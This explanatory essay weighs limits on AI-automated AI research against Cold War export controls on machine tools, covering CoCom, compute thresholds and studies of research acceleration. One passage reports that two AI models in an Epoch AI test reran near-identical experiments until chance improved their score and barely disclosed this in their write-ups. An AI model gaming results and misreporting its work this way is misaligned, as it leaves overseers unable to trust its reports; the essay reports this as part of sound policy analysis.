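# Limiting the Use of AI to Build AI: Lessons from Export Controls on Machine Tools

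## Machine tools, CoCom and AI that does AI research

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to develop AI systems. Companies that build large AI models now use them for much of the programming and some of the experiments that go into the next model. Some developers, campaigners and legislators want to restrict this. A use limit is any rule or technical measure that restricts using a model for AI research. It differs from limits on the chips that models run on or on the public release of models.

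Western governments faced a similar problem during the Cold War. Machine tools are the machines that make other machines. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies tried to keep the most advanced ones from the Soviet Union and other communist states through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Their experience bears on whether limits on how AI is used can work, and what downsides they would have.

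### Machine tools and numerical control

A machine tool is a powered machine that shapes metal parts. A lathe spins the workpiece against a cutting edge, while a milling machine moves a spinning cutter across the workpiece. Almost every product with metal parts depends on machine tools at some stage of production. This includes machine tools themselves, because other machine tools cut their spindles, screws and gears.

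Until the 1950s, machinists guided cuts by hand or with a mechanical template. Numerical control uses coded instructions instead. John Parsons, an American manufacturer of helicopter rotor blades, wanted to cut curved surfaces from calculated coordinates. With US Air Force funding, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a milling machine that took its instructions from punched tape, and they demonstrated it in 1952. Computers later replaced the tape.

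The number of axes a machine tool can move at once limits the shapes it can cut. A three-axis machine moves the cutter left and right, back and forth, and up and down. A five-axis machine can also tilt the cutter or the workpiece during the cut, which lets it follow a twisted surface such as a turbine blade or a ship's propeller.

Governments treated the machine tool industry as strategic for two reasons. First, machine tools are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. For example, a machine that cuts parts for an airliner can also cut parts for a bomber. Second, a country that buys a lathe can use it for decades to make shells and parts for more lathes. Western officials therefore hoped that withholding a fairly small number of advanced machines would hold back a wide range of Soviet weapons.

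### CoCom in outline

In November 1949 the United States and several West European governments agreed to coordinate which goods they would refuse to sell to the Soviet bloc, and CoCom began work in Paris in early 1950. It eventually had seventeen members: every NATO country of the time except Iceland, plus Japan and, from 1989, Australia. The members kept one list for munitions, one for atomic energy, and an industrial list for dual-use goods, which included advanced machine tools, computers and electronics.

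CoCom was an informal, largely secret arrangement with no treaty behind it. Its members made decisions unanimously, and each government applied them through its own export laws, licensing office and customs service, with varying strictness. In the best-known breach, in the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the Soviet Union with equipment for milling submarine propellers.

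After the Soviet Union collapsed, the members dissolved CoCom on 31 March 1994. Governments negotiated its replacement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, in 1995 and put it into operation in 1996, with Russia among the founding members. Participants agree on control lists and exchange information about sales, but none can veto another's exports.

### AI research automation and recursive self-improvement

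A machine tool makes parts for the next machine tool, but people design that machine and decide to build it. The same is still largely true of AI. The *Technical primer* published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 30 November 2026 describes AI agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects, the agents also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

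This work can reinforce itself, because more capable AI does more research and the research yields more capable AI. AISI reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for the limiting case, in which the process needs no human intervention. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses the term similarly, for a system that could autonomously design and develop its own successor. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable.

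The distinction matters when drafting a use limit because a rule against AI research automation would affect the daily work of thousands of engineers, whereas nobody has yet achieved recursive self-improvement.

### How far automation had gone by late 2026

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures about its own work. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls that "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code rather than their value. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, concluded from the figure that coding agents alone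 had more than doubled researchers' effective output, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old (Kwa 2026), though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

AI's results are more mixed in research than in programming. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. In this test, the goal and the measure of success are both fixed in advance.

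Anthropic has also tried a more open-ended problem, asking whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. A group of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

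AI models are still weakest at choosing what to do next. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen a poor next step, and asked models for a better one. A Claude model acting as judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

All of this comes from a company that sells the models and chose what to measure. The main outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, spent eleven weeks from August to October 2026 on Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the central judgment. Most of the team thought that Anthropic was improving its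 models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the team said that a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising.

Part of that judgment rests on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other reasonable assumptions about the benchmarks, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included.

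It is harder to say how much of the acceleration is due to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Readers cannot check the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers go faster.

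These figures allow a rough estimate of what a use limit could have achieved in October 2026. If Anthropic's pace had doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, taking the models away from its researchers would have lowered the pace from 2 to about 1.2 times the earlier rate, a cut of 40%. If the pace had risen only to 1.4 times the earlier rate, the cut would have been about 23%. Both estimates are probably somewhat low, because AI was already helping during the earlier period. Even so, the limit would have slowed research without coming close to halting it, since people would have kept working and computing power would have kept growing.

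The effect could become much larger. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress conceals a far greater speedup of the researchers themselves. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The argument runs in three steps:

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speedup is due to AI.
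2. Better algorithms in turn require both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress varies with the square root of labour. Improving algorithms two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times the labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing merely to hold the new pace. That brings Cotra to a figure of perhaps ten times.

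In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speedup at about twelve times, which fits the estimate. But METR treated those polls as very loose evidence, and Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain. It depends heavily on the second step. If experiments are the scarcer input, as they may be when dozens of ideas need testing on the same chips, extra labour speeds up research less than the square root implies.

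A test by the research group Epoch AI points to the limits of what models can do alone. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe how the group asked two models to invent a new technique for post-training, the training that follows a model's main training run. The benchmark was a recent method by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen this method. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) and no internet access.

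Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after the researchers accounted for how much its technique slowed training. The technique also seemed to borrow from earlier methods. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and mentioned this barely or not at all in their write-ups. Newer models, whose training data probably included the human method, did better but still fell short of it.

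The results from METR and Epoch AI are compatible because METR studied a company in which people direct a lot of AI labour, while Epoch AI studied models working without human direction. Together, the results suggest that AI research automation was already substantial by late 2026, but that recursive self-improvement had not begun. However, Epoch AI's evidence covers only one research problem, and the tested models that did not know the answer were no longer the newest when the results came out.

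### The case for use limits and the case against

People who want limits worry first about speed. AISI warns that AI capabilities useful for cyberattacks or biological weapons could arrive sooner, and that progress could outrun the ability to measure capabilities, assess risks and test safeguards. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads METR's findings as a sign that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, though he is extrapolating from a short and disputed trend. Some of the concern also comes from inside the industry, including from Anthropic, the company whose acceleration METR was measuring. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that in September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their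 models so that safety work could catch up.

A second worry is loss of human control. As AI systems do more of the work, each generation has more influence on the next. Anthropic describes how the occasional misbehaviour of present models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood. The misleading write-ups in Epoch AI's test, which meant people had to check every result themselves, are a mild form of this problem. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 2026 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

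The third is concentration of power. Anthropic expects that a company of 100 people could come to do the work of 10,000 or more, and notes that governments could use the same capacity to surveil whole populations. As Brinsa observes, a developer can also use a new model to work on its successor long before outsiders know the model exists, so the developer's lead may grow without their noticing.

Opponents reply that a limit restrains only the developers who comply with it. Anthropic thinks an effective slowdown would probably be good, but warns that one that lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. It says a pause by a single company would mostly change which developer leads. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in this argument, but that does not make it wrong. CoCom's members had a similar worry about losing sales to firms outside their controls.

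A limit could also delay the great benefits for science and medicine that Anthropic expects from faster AI progress. It would restrict some safety research too. Claude's agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a strong one, which is one of the questions that people worried about losing control of AI most want answered. The danger itself is also disputed. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, draws on a workshop at which experts disagreed about how far AI research could be automated.

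## Testing whether the comparison holds

Machine tools and AI models both help to make more of their own kind, so a small leak of either could grow into a large one. But both also need inputs that people supply, such as steel, chips and designs. The comparison therefore depends on how much of the growth comes from the tools or models themselves and how much comes from these inputs.

### How machine tools multiply

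*Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910* (Rosenberg, 1963) traces how the American machine tool industry developed by serving other industries. Before 1840, a typical workshop made many kinds of machinery for nearby customers because machinery was expensive to transport. Railways lowered this cost, and firms began to specialise.

Techniques then passed from one industry to the next. The armoury at Harper's Ferry was forging gun parts in dies by 1827, and sewing-machine makers adopted the method in 1856. Albert Pope built the first Columbia bicycle in a corner of a sewing-machine factory in 1878. Toolmakers developed new turret lathes to form bicycle wheel hubs. These lathes hold several cutting tools and bring each into use in turn. Locomotive builders later used the same lathes for crankpins. After 1900, carmakers bought 25 to 30% of the machine-tool industry's output.

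Rosenberg used the term "technological convergence" to describe how industries with unrelated products came to rely on the same metalworking methods. In *Technological change in ICT*, Bresnahan (2019) stresses the pool of knowledge that competing toolmakers built up as a result, and applies the idea to computing.

This history supports a weaker claim than self-reproduction. Machine tools did make machine tools, but makers of guns, bicycles and cars paid for many of the improvements. The loop is also hard to measure, since even the industry's total output is uncertain. *Machine Tool Output, 1861–1910* (McDougall, 1966) describes "a data problem of formidable proportions".

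Grigorii Feldman, an economist at the Soviet state planning agency Gosplan, put the stronger claim in mathematical form. He wanted to know how fast the country could industrialise. *National Income and Its Growth* (Feldman 1928) divides the economy into two sectors. One keeps consumption at its current level, and the other makes the additional capital, such as machines and buildings, that both sectors need to grow. A weaving loom can't be used to build a rolling mill, so the capital already in each sector limits what planners can do next.

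When the two sectors grow at the same rate, that rate equals the capital-making sector's yearly output per unit of its own capital, multiplied by its share of all capital. In one of Feldman's examples, the sector produces 0.485 units a year for each unit of its capital. The economy then grows by 8.1% a year if the sector holds a sixth of the country's capital, and by 16.2% if it holds a third. In the second part of the study, *The Interdependence of the Rates of Growth of the Quantities* (1928), Feldman showed that the sector cannot grow faster than its output per unit of capital, even if it keeps everything it makes. In this example, that limit is 48.5% a year.

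Later economists often simplify the model, as in *Simple Equations of the Fel'dman Model*, so that growth depends on one decision, which is what share of new machines planners assign to making more machines. Suppose machine-making machines produce half their own value in new machines each year, half of those new machines go back into machine-making, and 5% of the old stock wears out. The stock of machine-making machines then grows by 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.05, or 20% a year.

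The Soviet Union tried something close to this. *The Analytical Method of Constructing Perspective Plans* (Feldman, 1929) applied the model to the First Five-Year Plan, which aimed to raise annual growth from 7.5% to about 17%. *Fel'dman, Grigorii Alexandrovich* (Ellman, 2018) says that Feldman is regarded as the father of the "heavy industry first" strategy, but that later experience revealed its limitations. Between 1950 and 1985, investment rose from 15% to over 30% of Soviet output. Yet by Western estimates, annual growth in output per worker fell from 6% in the 1950s to 1% in the 1980s.

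The decline had several causes, but it shows the weakness of assuming that each machine will always yield the same output. Feldman had warned that growth could fall if the country used its capital less effectively. The model also assumed a closed economy with plenty of labour. CoCom mattered because the Soviet Union could buy machines from abroad that it could not make.

### When AI research feeds on itself

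Other technologies already help to improve themselves. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of computer chips, which run the software used to design better chips. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Economists have since explained why this conclusion does not follow.

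In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) replace Feldman's stock of machines with algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. More efficient algorithms produce more capable models, which speed up the search for further improvements, but those improvements usually become harder to find.

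The outcome depends on how much the pace of improvement rises when algorithms become 1% more efficient. If it rises by more than 1%, growth accelerates even with no additional people or chips. If it rises by exactly 1%, growth continues at a steady rate. If it rises by less, growth fades unless people keep adding resources.

Cunningham and colleagues turn this into a test with three parts:

- The first is the return to research, meaning how much efficiency grows for a given growth in research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the value is about 1.
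- The second is how much a more efficient algorithm raises a model's capability. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, the value is about 6.5.
- The third is how much research effort rises with each extra point on the index. Given the other two values, it must exceed about 15% for progress to sustain its own acceleration.

The third number is the hardest to measure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them about four times as fast. A fourfold speedup over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded, so the loop had about 60% of the strength it needed. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, but also that the speedup per point has been rising.

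By October 2026, Anthropic staff who were polled reported a speedup of about twelve times. Over the same 16 points, that would be roughly 16% a point, just above the threshold. But the models in use by then had gained more points, which lowers the figure. A speedup in people's own tasks also overstates the gain in research as a whole, since research depends on chips as well as labour. The polls are therefore weak evidence that the loop had become self-sustaining, though they suggest it was getting stronger.

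Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that an intelligence explosion requires fast enough improvement in both the share of research tasks AI can do and the amount of work it does with each chip. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks that still need people slow the rest of the research, and if it only learns new tasks, the same chips have to cover more of them. Tadepalli expresses each rate of improvement as a return to research, and both returns must exceed 1.

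| | Central estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the share of tasks AI can do | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Growth in work done per unit of computing power | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

The efficiency estimate is barely above the threshold, with each doubling of cumulative research making AI about 2.1 times as efficient. Other studies that Tadepalli lists give central estimates from 0.83, for computer chess, to 1.89, for language models. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. This share depends on ranges chosen to span a small and noisy literature, so it is not the probability of an explosion.

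Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop has been while people still do much of the work, whereas Tadepalli asks where recent trends would lead as AI takes over more of it. Their 60% is therefore not directly comparable with Tadepalli's result, which looks more favourable to an explosion.

An acceleration could also be brief or narrow. If AI improves only some parts of the training process, the other parts eventually limit progress. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues think that models may improve quickly at tasks that are easy to check, such as optimising code, without improving as much at the rest.

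### Whether chips are the bottleneck

Tadepalli's model leaves out one problem: extra AI researchers may have to wait for chips on which to run their experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle the matter with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far the companies responded by using more computing power per employee. If it is above 1, extra labour can largely make up for a shortage of chips, for example through better-designed experiments. If it is near zero, extra labour is almost useless without extra chips.

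The first model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would allow an explosion. The second assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current AI models. Since those AI models keep growing, each experiment becomes more expensive even as chips become cheaper. Under this assumption, the estimated elasticity was about zero, which would make an explosion implausible.

The data are too poor to choose between the two results. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. A later estimate by Epoch AI, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, suggests that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year was used for final training runs. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that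 their second result could be badly wrong if the ratio of research to training computing changed over time.

How much a use limit would slow AI progress depends on which side of this dispute is right. If chips are the bottleneck, people may already have enough ideas to use all the available chips. Stopping AI systems from doing research would then slow progress only a little, and a limit on chips would slow it more. If AI labour can make up for a shortage of chips, a use limit could have a large effect, and so could a violation of it.

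### How much time a leak buys

When machine tools are used to make more machine tools, a leak can be measured by the years of growth it saves the buyer. Suppose a buyer's tools make enough new ones to increase its stock by 20% a year. After two years, the stock will be 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 times its present size. A smuggled shipment equal to 44% of the present stock would bring it to that size at once, putting the buyer two years ahead.

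For a shipment equal to a fraction *s* of the stock, and a yearly growth rate *g*, the head start in years is:

log(1 + *s*) / log(1 + *g*)

A shipment equal to 10% of the stock would save this buyer about six months. If the stock grew by only 5% a year, the 44% shipment would save the buyer about seven and a half years. Leaks therefore save the most time for buyers that can make little themselves.

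The result changes if the growth rate depends on the size of the stock. In the table below, every buyer's stock initially grows 20% a year, and every buyer receives a shipment equal to 44% of its stock. A stock that is 44% larger grows a sixth more slowly in the slowing case and a fifth faster in the accelerating case.

| Growth | Head start | Extra stock after five years, compared with no shipment |
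|---|---|---|
| Slowing | 2.2 years | 29% |
| Steady | 2.0 years | 44% |
| Accelerating | 1.8 years | 108% |

In all three cases the head start stays the same length, because the shipment moves the buyer further along the path it was already on. But when growth accelerates, even a slightly shorter head start becomes far more valuable, so a self-sustaining acceleration in AI would make even a brief leak serious. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI with a fixed supply of people and chips is still in the slowing case, but in practice companies keep adding chips. If new chips drive most of the growth, the head start shrinks, because a developer with better algorithms still has to wait for the next delivery.

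The calculation also assumes that the buyer uses the new machines to make more machines. If it uses them to mill propellers, its submarines become quieter but its stock of machines does not compound. The calculation treats all machines as equal, too, but a single machine of a type the buyer cannot build may be worth far more than its share of the stock.

### Likenesses and differences

The two cases are most alike in how their loops work. Each loop depends on outside inputs, so a government can try to restrict the inputs instead of the tool. Each also draws on skills that transfer easily between uses. A model trained to write ordinary software becomes better at writing code for AI research, much as lathes for bicycle hubs turned out to suit locomotives. A limit on AI research is therefore likely to restrict some related work too, and any related work that is allowed will keep improving the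 tool.

An exporter usually can't track a machine after it leaves the factory. In *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, Galeev and Sastry describe this as one of CoCom's frequent failures. But a developer that rents out access to a model on its own computers can see the requests and cut off a customer at any time. Suppose a rival secretly uses a model for six months and does research 1.4 times as fast. It completes 8.4 months of work, a gain of about ten weeks. Cutting off access stops the gain from growing, though the rival keeps what it has learned.

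That advantage disappears if someone obtains the model's weights, the trained parameters that determine how it behaves. Building a second machine tool takes metal and months of labour, whereas weights can be copied almost for free. Counting units, as in the 44% shipment, then makes little sense, because anyone with one copy can make more. The number of copies the holder can run at once matters instead. As Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, many automated researchers could work in parallel for as long as computing power is available. A control on weights must therefore prevent almost every leak, while an imperfect control on chips can still do some good.

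Machine tools also need skilled operators, maintenance and spare parts. Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg were still updating and tuning the software at Soviet sites between 1982 and 1984. Galeev and Sastry argue that the Soviet computer industry suffered badly from its lack of access to foreign engineers and their practical knowledge, although Feldman had dismissed the idea that skilled labour would be a lasting obstacle. Poor coordination wasted some of the technology that did get through. A truck factory, military plants, the state tourism operator and the Soviet Olympic Committee could all be trying to get the same IBM computer.

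These obstacles gave CoCom some protection even when its controls failed. Controls on AI would probably have less of this protection. Running a large model takes chips and engineers, but the model can help write and repair the software around it. A thief might therefore put stolen weights to use much faster than a Soviet factory could learn to use a foreign milling machine. Chan and colleagues expect some difficulty fitting AI into research, so some delay would remain.

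The largest difference is that the strongest user of an AI model is often the company that made it. Export controls apply when goods or knowledge pass to someone else, which gives officials a licence application to refuse or a shipment to stop. When a developer uses its own model to build the next one, nothing is sold and nothing has to cross a border. CoCom never had to deal with this because it wanted its members' factories to use the best machine tools available. It was trying to preserve a lead, whereas many supporters of use limits want to slow the leaders as well. A rule that applied only to customers would leave the fastest research untouched, and would rely on companies that benefit from being exempt to enforce it.

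## Deciding what to control: the machine, the know-how or the use

A limit must describe what it restricts clearly enough for a licensing officer or an engineer to recognise it. Cold War officials could restrict finished machines, the knowledge needed to make them, or what a buyer did with either, and each option left different things unrestricted. People drafting limits on AI research face similar choices.

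### The argument for controlling know-how

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, made the main case for controlling know-how in *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976). The study is known as the Bucy report after its chairman, J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments. Its four panels studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors, and all four concluded that a country gains most from learning in detail how to design and manufacture products. A government that releases this know-how cannot take it back, and the recipient can build on it.

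The Bucy report gave priority to three kinds of export:

- detailed instructions for design and manufacturing, especially when teaching comes with them
- keystone equipment for manufacturing, inspection and testing
- products that come with advanced instructions for operating, applying or maintaining them.

Its test for keystone equipment is uniqueness. If a production line needs one special machine and everything else on it is general-purpose, that machine determines whether the line can run. Computer-controlled equipment often qualifies because it is fast, precise and able to switch between products.

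The panels also ranked 17 ways of passing on technology. The highest-ranked were turnkey factories, which a supplier builds and hands over ready to run, and licences that include extensive teaching. Product sales without technical data ranked near the bottom, just above sales literature and trade exhibits. Taking a product apart rarely showed a buyer how to manufacture it. The task force therefore wanted officials to approve most product sales quickly and spend their time on the few dangerous transactions. The export control office received more than 200 licence requests a day and seemed to treat them all alike.

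For products that stayed under control, the task force wanted officials to consider what an item could do, not what the buyer promised to do with it. It advised against using end-use statements to control know-how at all, and against relying on them to keep manufacturing equipment out of military factories. This advice poses a problem for supporters of use limits, which depend on what a model is used for. However, a developer that hosts its own model doesn't have to rely on users' promises.

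The task force also thought the United States could release small improvements once the buyer was close to making them itself, but should withhold any advance that would let the buyer leap ahead. Breakthroughs are easier to protect at first, because the few people who understand them know their value.

Most panel members were executives from the companies that made these products. Their advice would have freed much of their export trade while protecting the knowledge behind their lead. They also admitted that the ranking was arbitrary, although the four panels' versions were very similar.

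### A list that grew too long

Congress adopted the Bucy recommendations in the Export Administration Act of 1979. *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* (Wallerstein and Snyder, 1991) describes this as a shift from finished products to know-how, keystone equipment and turnkey factories. The act required the Defense Department to compile a Militarily Critical Technologies List, which Congress expected to become part of U.S. export controls.

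The task force had been told to identify every technology that needed the most protection, but it studied four industries instead and hoped that others would copy the method. The Defense Department tried to cover everything. Its specialists listed the technologies that mattered to weapons, which took in much of modern industry. The full version of the list ran to hundreds of pages and was classified, so exporters could not check their products against it. Many entries named a process without a measurement to separate sensitive versions from ordinary ones.

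Know-how was also hard to control abroad because, as the Bucy report had pointed out, some CoCom members had legal powers over products but not over technical data. In practice, officials used the new list mainly as a reference when they reviewed licences and drafted proposals for CoCom, and export controls still relied mostly on lists of products.

The idea of keystone equipment lasted longer. A white paper by US intelligence agencies, which the Congressional Research Service (1982) reproduced, included keystone manufacturing and test equipment in its definition of technology.

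### Axes and micrometres

Machine tools were easier to define because officials could use figures from a data sheet. The two that mattered most were the number of axes a machine could move at once and its positioning accuracy, or how close the tool comes to the point where the controller sends it. Metalworking machinery was the first of ten groups on CoCom's list of embargoed industrial goods, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter in a 1979 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

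CoCom kept changing what it controlled. Its embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, then fell to 170 by August 1954 and 149 by March 1976. Members reviewed the lists every three or four years, weighing an item's military uses against how easily communist countries could make it, buy it elsewhere or copy it. The American teams that did this work tended to dissolve between reviews, which delayed the next one.

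Between reviews, members relied on exceptions. In 1978 they approved 1,035 sales of items on the embargo list, and the United States had requested 500 of them. Some were probably harmless, and the number of exceptions suggests that the list covered more than members wanted to block.

CoCom made its largest late revision to the industrial list as communist governments fell in eastern Europe. In June 1990, its members agreed to drop about 30 of the list's 116 categories and replace the rest with a shorter "core list". The core list took effect in September 1991 and put machine tools under "materials processing", one of its nine broad fields.

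The Wassenaar Arrangement took over much of this list. In 1996 it controlled:

- lathes that could move two or more axes together and had a positioning accuracy better than 6 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre)
- milling machines with the same accuracy that could move three straight axes and one rotary axis together
- milling machines that could move five or more axes together, whatever their accuracy.

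In the mid-2010s, Wassenaar's members replaced accuracy with repeatability, which measures how closely a tool returns to the same point when it approaches from the same direction. Software can correct an error that stays constant but not one that varies each time, so repeatability shows more than accuracy does about how well a machine is built. The current list also applies a limit to five-axis machines, controlling those with less than a metre of travel only if their repeatability is 0.9 micrometres or better.

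An inspector with a laser can determine whether a machine meets this definition. But the figures are only a proxy for governments' main concern, the weapons a machine could help make.

### The Bryant grinders

The best-known dispute over a single type of machine shows how hard it is to infer military effects from such figures. Bryant Chucking Grinder, a company in Springfield, Vermont, made the Centalign-B, which ground the grooves for the balls in miniature ball bearings. Precise bearings of this size can support the spinning wheel of a gyroscope, which a missile uses to sense how it is turning. They also have many civilian uses in instruments.

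The Soviet Union tried to buy several dozen of the grinders around 1960. The Commerce Department approved the sale, but the Kennedy administration stopped it after the Defense Department and a Senate subcommittee objected. In 1972 the Nixon administration licensed just over 160 for export. Supporters of the sale argued that the Soviet Union could by then buy comparable machines from other countries.

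A few years later, new versions of the Soviet SS-18 and SS-19 missiles seemed accurate enough to threaten American missiles in their silos. Critics blamed the grinders, and the sale became a standard example of the damage trade could do.

The evidence for this is weak. Both missiles were in flight tests by 1973, so their designers must have chosen the original guidance systems before the machines could have made much difference. Accuracy also depends on accelerometers, onboard computers, the correction of known errors and the shape of the warhead. The public case rested mostly on the timing and the suitability of the bearings, not on a documented link between the machines and a particular guidance system. The grinders could still have helped the Soviet Union make good bearings in larger numbers or with less waste, which may have mattered for later versions of the missiles.

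A control based on the number of axes would not have covered the Centalign-B, because the machine did a simple job, cutting a round groove, extremely well. An accuracy threshold would have covered it, along with grinders for civilian bearings. The Bucy report's uniqueness test seems the most useful here, but it depends on whether Swiss, Italian or Japanese machines were as good and on what Soviet factories could already do, and both were in dispute.

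### Five ways to define restricted AI research

Three imaginary projects help to compare the main definitions proposed for AI:

- A student trains a small language model, using an AI assistant to write the code.
- A safety team has AI agents plan and run experiments on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one.
- A laboratory's agents redesign its pretraining, the long main training run that gives a model most of its abilities.

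Most supporters of use limits would want to leave the student alone and restrict the laboratory. They would probably disagree about the safety team.

| Definition | Student | Safety team | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Allowed | Allowed if its training runs are small | Allowed until the full-scale run |
| Measured effect | Allowed | Depends on the company's overall pace | Depends on the company's overall pace |
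| Type of task | Allowed, but easy to flag by mistake | Mostly allowed | Restricted |
| Degree of autonomy | Allowed | Allowed with safeguards | Allowed only with safeguards or a licence |
| Research field | Allowed, unless the topic is better training | Depends on the topic | Prohibited |

#### Training compute

Training compute is the closest equivalent to an axis count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses it to set limits in a draft treaty. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need neither.

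By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes six FLOP per parameter for each token (piece of text) it learns from. If the student's model has 100 million parameters and learns from 10 billion tokens, training takes 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the lower threshold.

The laboratory's agents could stay below the approval threshold too. Suppose they test each idea by training a billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens. Each test takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so they could run thousands without needing approval for any of them. The treaty would stop the laboratory from using the results in a huge new model, but the agents would already have done the research.

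Better algorithms also weaken a fixed threshold. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, as recent trends suggest, then after two years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what once took 9 × 10²⁴, about twice the compute that Scher and colleagues estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025. To hold ability constant, the treaty's members would have to cut the limit to about 10²³ over those two years. CoCom mostly loosened its controls over time, giving up control of older machines as they became common. Each cut to a compute limit would ban training runs that had been legal, so it would probably meet more resistance than loosening did.

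#### Measured effect

Anthropic defines its threshold by how much AI speeds up progress. According to Cotra, the version that took effect in July 2026 has two conditions. The first is that Anthropic sees, or expects to see, its models improving twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research. The second is that AI research automation, rather than extra computing power, is plausibly the cause.

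In a June safety assessment of its new Claude models, Anthropic (2026) considered whether Mythos 5 could substitute for its research scientists and engineers. It concluded that the model did not seem close to doing so, especially for senior staff, and that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of progress.

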